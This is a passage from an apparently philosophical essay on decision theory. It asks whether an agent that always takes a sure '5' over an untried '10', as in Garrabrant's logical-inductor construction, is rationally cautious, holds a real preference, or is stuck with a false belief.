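The case for accepting ignorance is stronger when some mistakes may be impossible to recover from. Someone who refuses to eat an unfamiliar mushroom may miss a good meal, but if the mushroom is deadly, they won't be able to use what they learn from eating it. An agent facing such risks has to remain ignorant about some of its options unless it can ask someone who knows more. A standard that counts all such ignorance as irrational would require agents to take risks that no sensible person would take.

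This is a good defence of the person who avoids the mushroom, but a poor one of the agent that takes the 5. Even if the 10 brought nothing, the agent would lose only half a unit of utility, once, by trying it. An agent that knows this can't use the danger of traps as a reason never to try the 10.

Caution also doesn't require a low opinion of the untried option. A person can think the mushroom is probably delicious and still refuse to eat it because of a small chance of death. But if the 10 can bring only 0 or 1, the agent's estimate of 0.01 amounts to 99% confidence that it brings nothing, and the danger of traps doesn't justify that confidence.

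A defender could answer that an agent needs an estimate for each option to rank them, and that without evidence 0.4 is as reasonable as 0.6. This seems right for an agent that cannot prove what the 10 brings. But only the agent that starts at 0.6 is sure to learn what it brings, so two agents that start out equally reasonable can later get very different amounts of value.

### Whether the agent prefers the 5

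A 2026 proposal suggests that the agent isn't making a mistake. It treats preferences as a tool for predicting what an agent will do. The agent takes the 5 every day, so on this view it strongly prefers the 5, and the utility function that ranks the 10 higher does not describe it. The order of the traders encodes this preference, and a different order would produce an agent that prefers the 10.

This view has some appeal because people can differ in character without being worse reasoners, and the order of traders could be a simple model of such differences.

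But a preference and a false belief respond differently to new information. If someone forced the agent to take the 10 once, the pessimist would go broke and the agent would take the 10 from then on. An agent that really preferred the 5 would go back to it. The agent with the false belief would also switch if its market made full use of a proof that the 10 brings 1, but a proof about utility would give an agent that simply liked the 5 no reason to switch.

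An observer who only sees the agent take the 5 can't tell the two explanations apart, and both predict its next choice. But the same reasoning would classify other lasting mistakes as preferences. Rothschild's seller, having settled on the worse price, would count as preferring lower profits, even though the seller would change the price on learning the truth.

There is an answer to the worry that the proposal covers only what the agent does. If the agent's behaviour conflicted with its predictions, a wealthy trader would be pushing it towards the 10 and might eventually succeed. In Garrabrant's construction, no such conflict arises, however much utility the agent gives up, because it correctly predicts every day that it will take the 5 and get 0.5.
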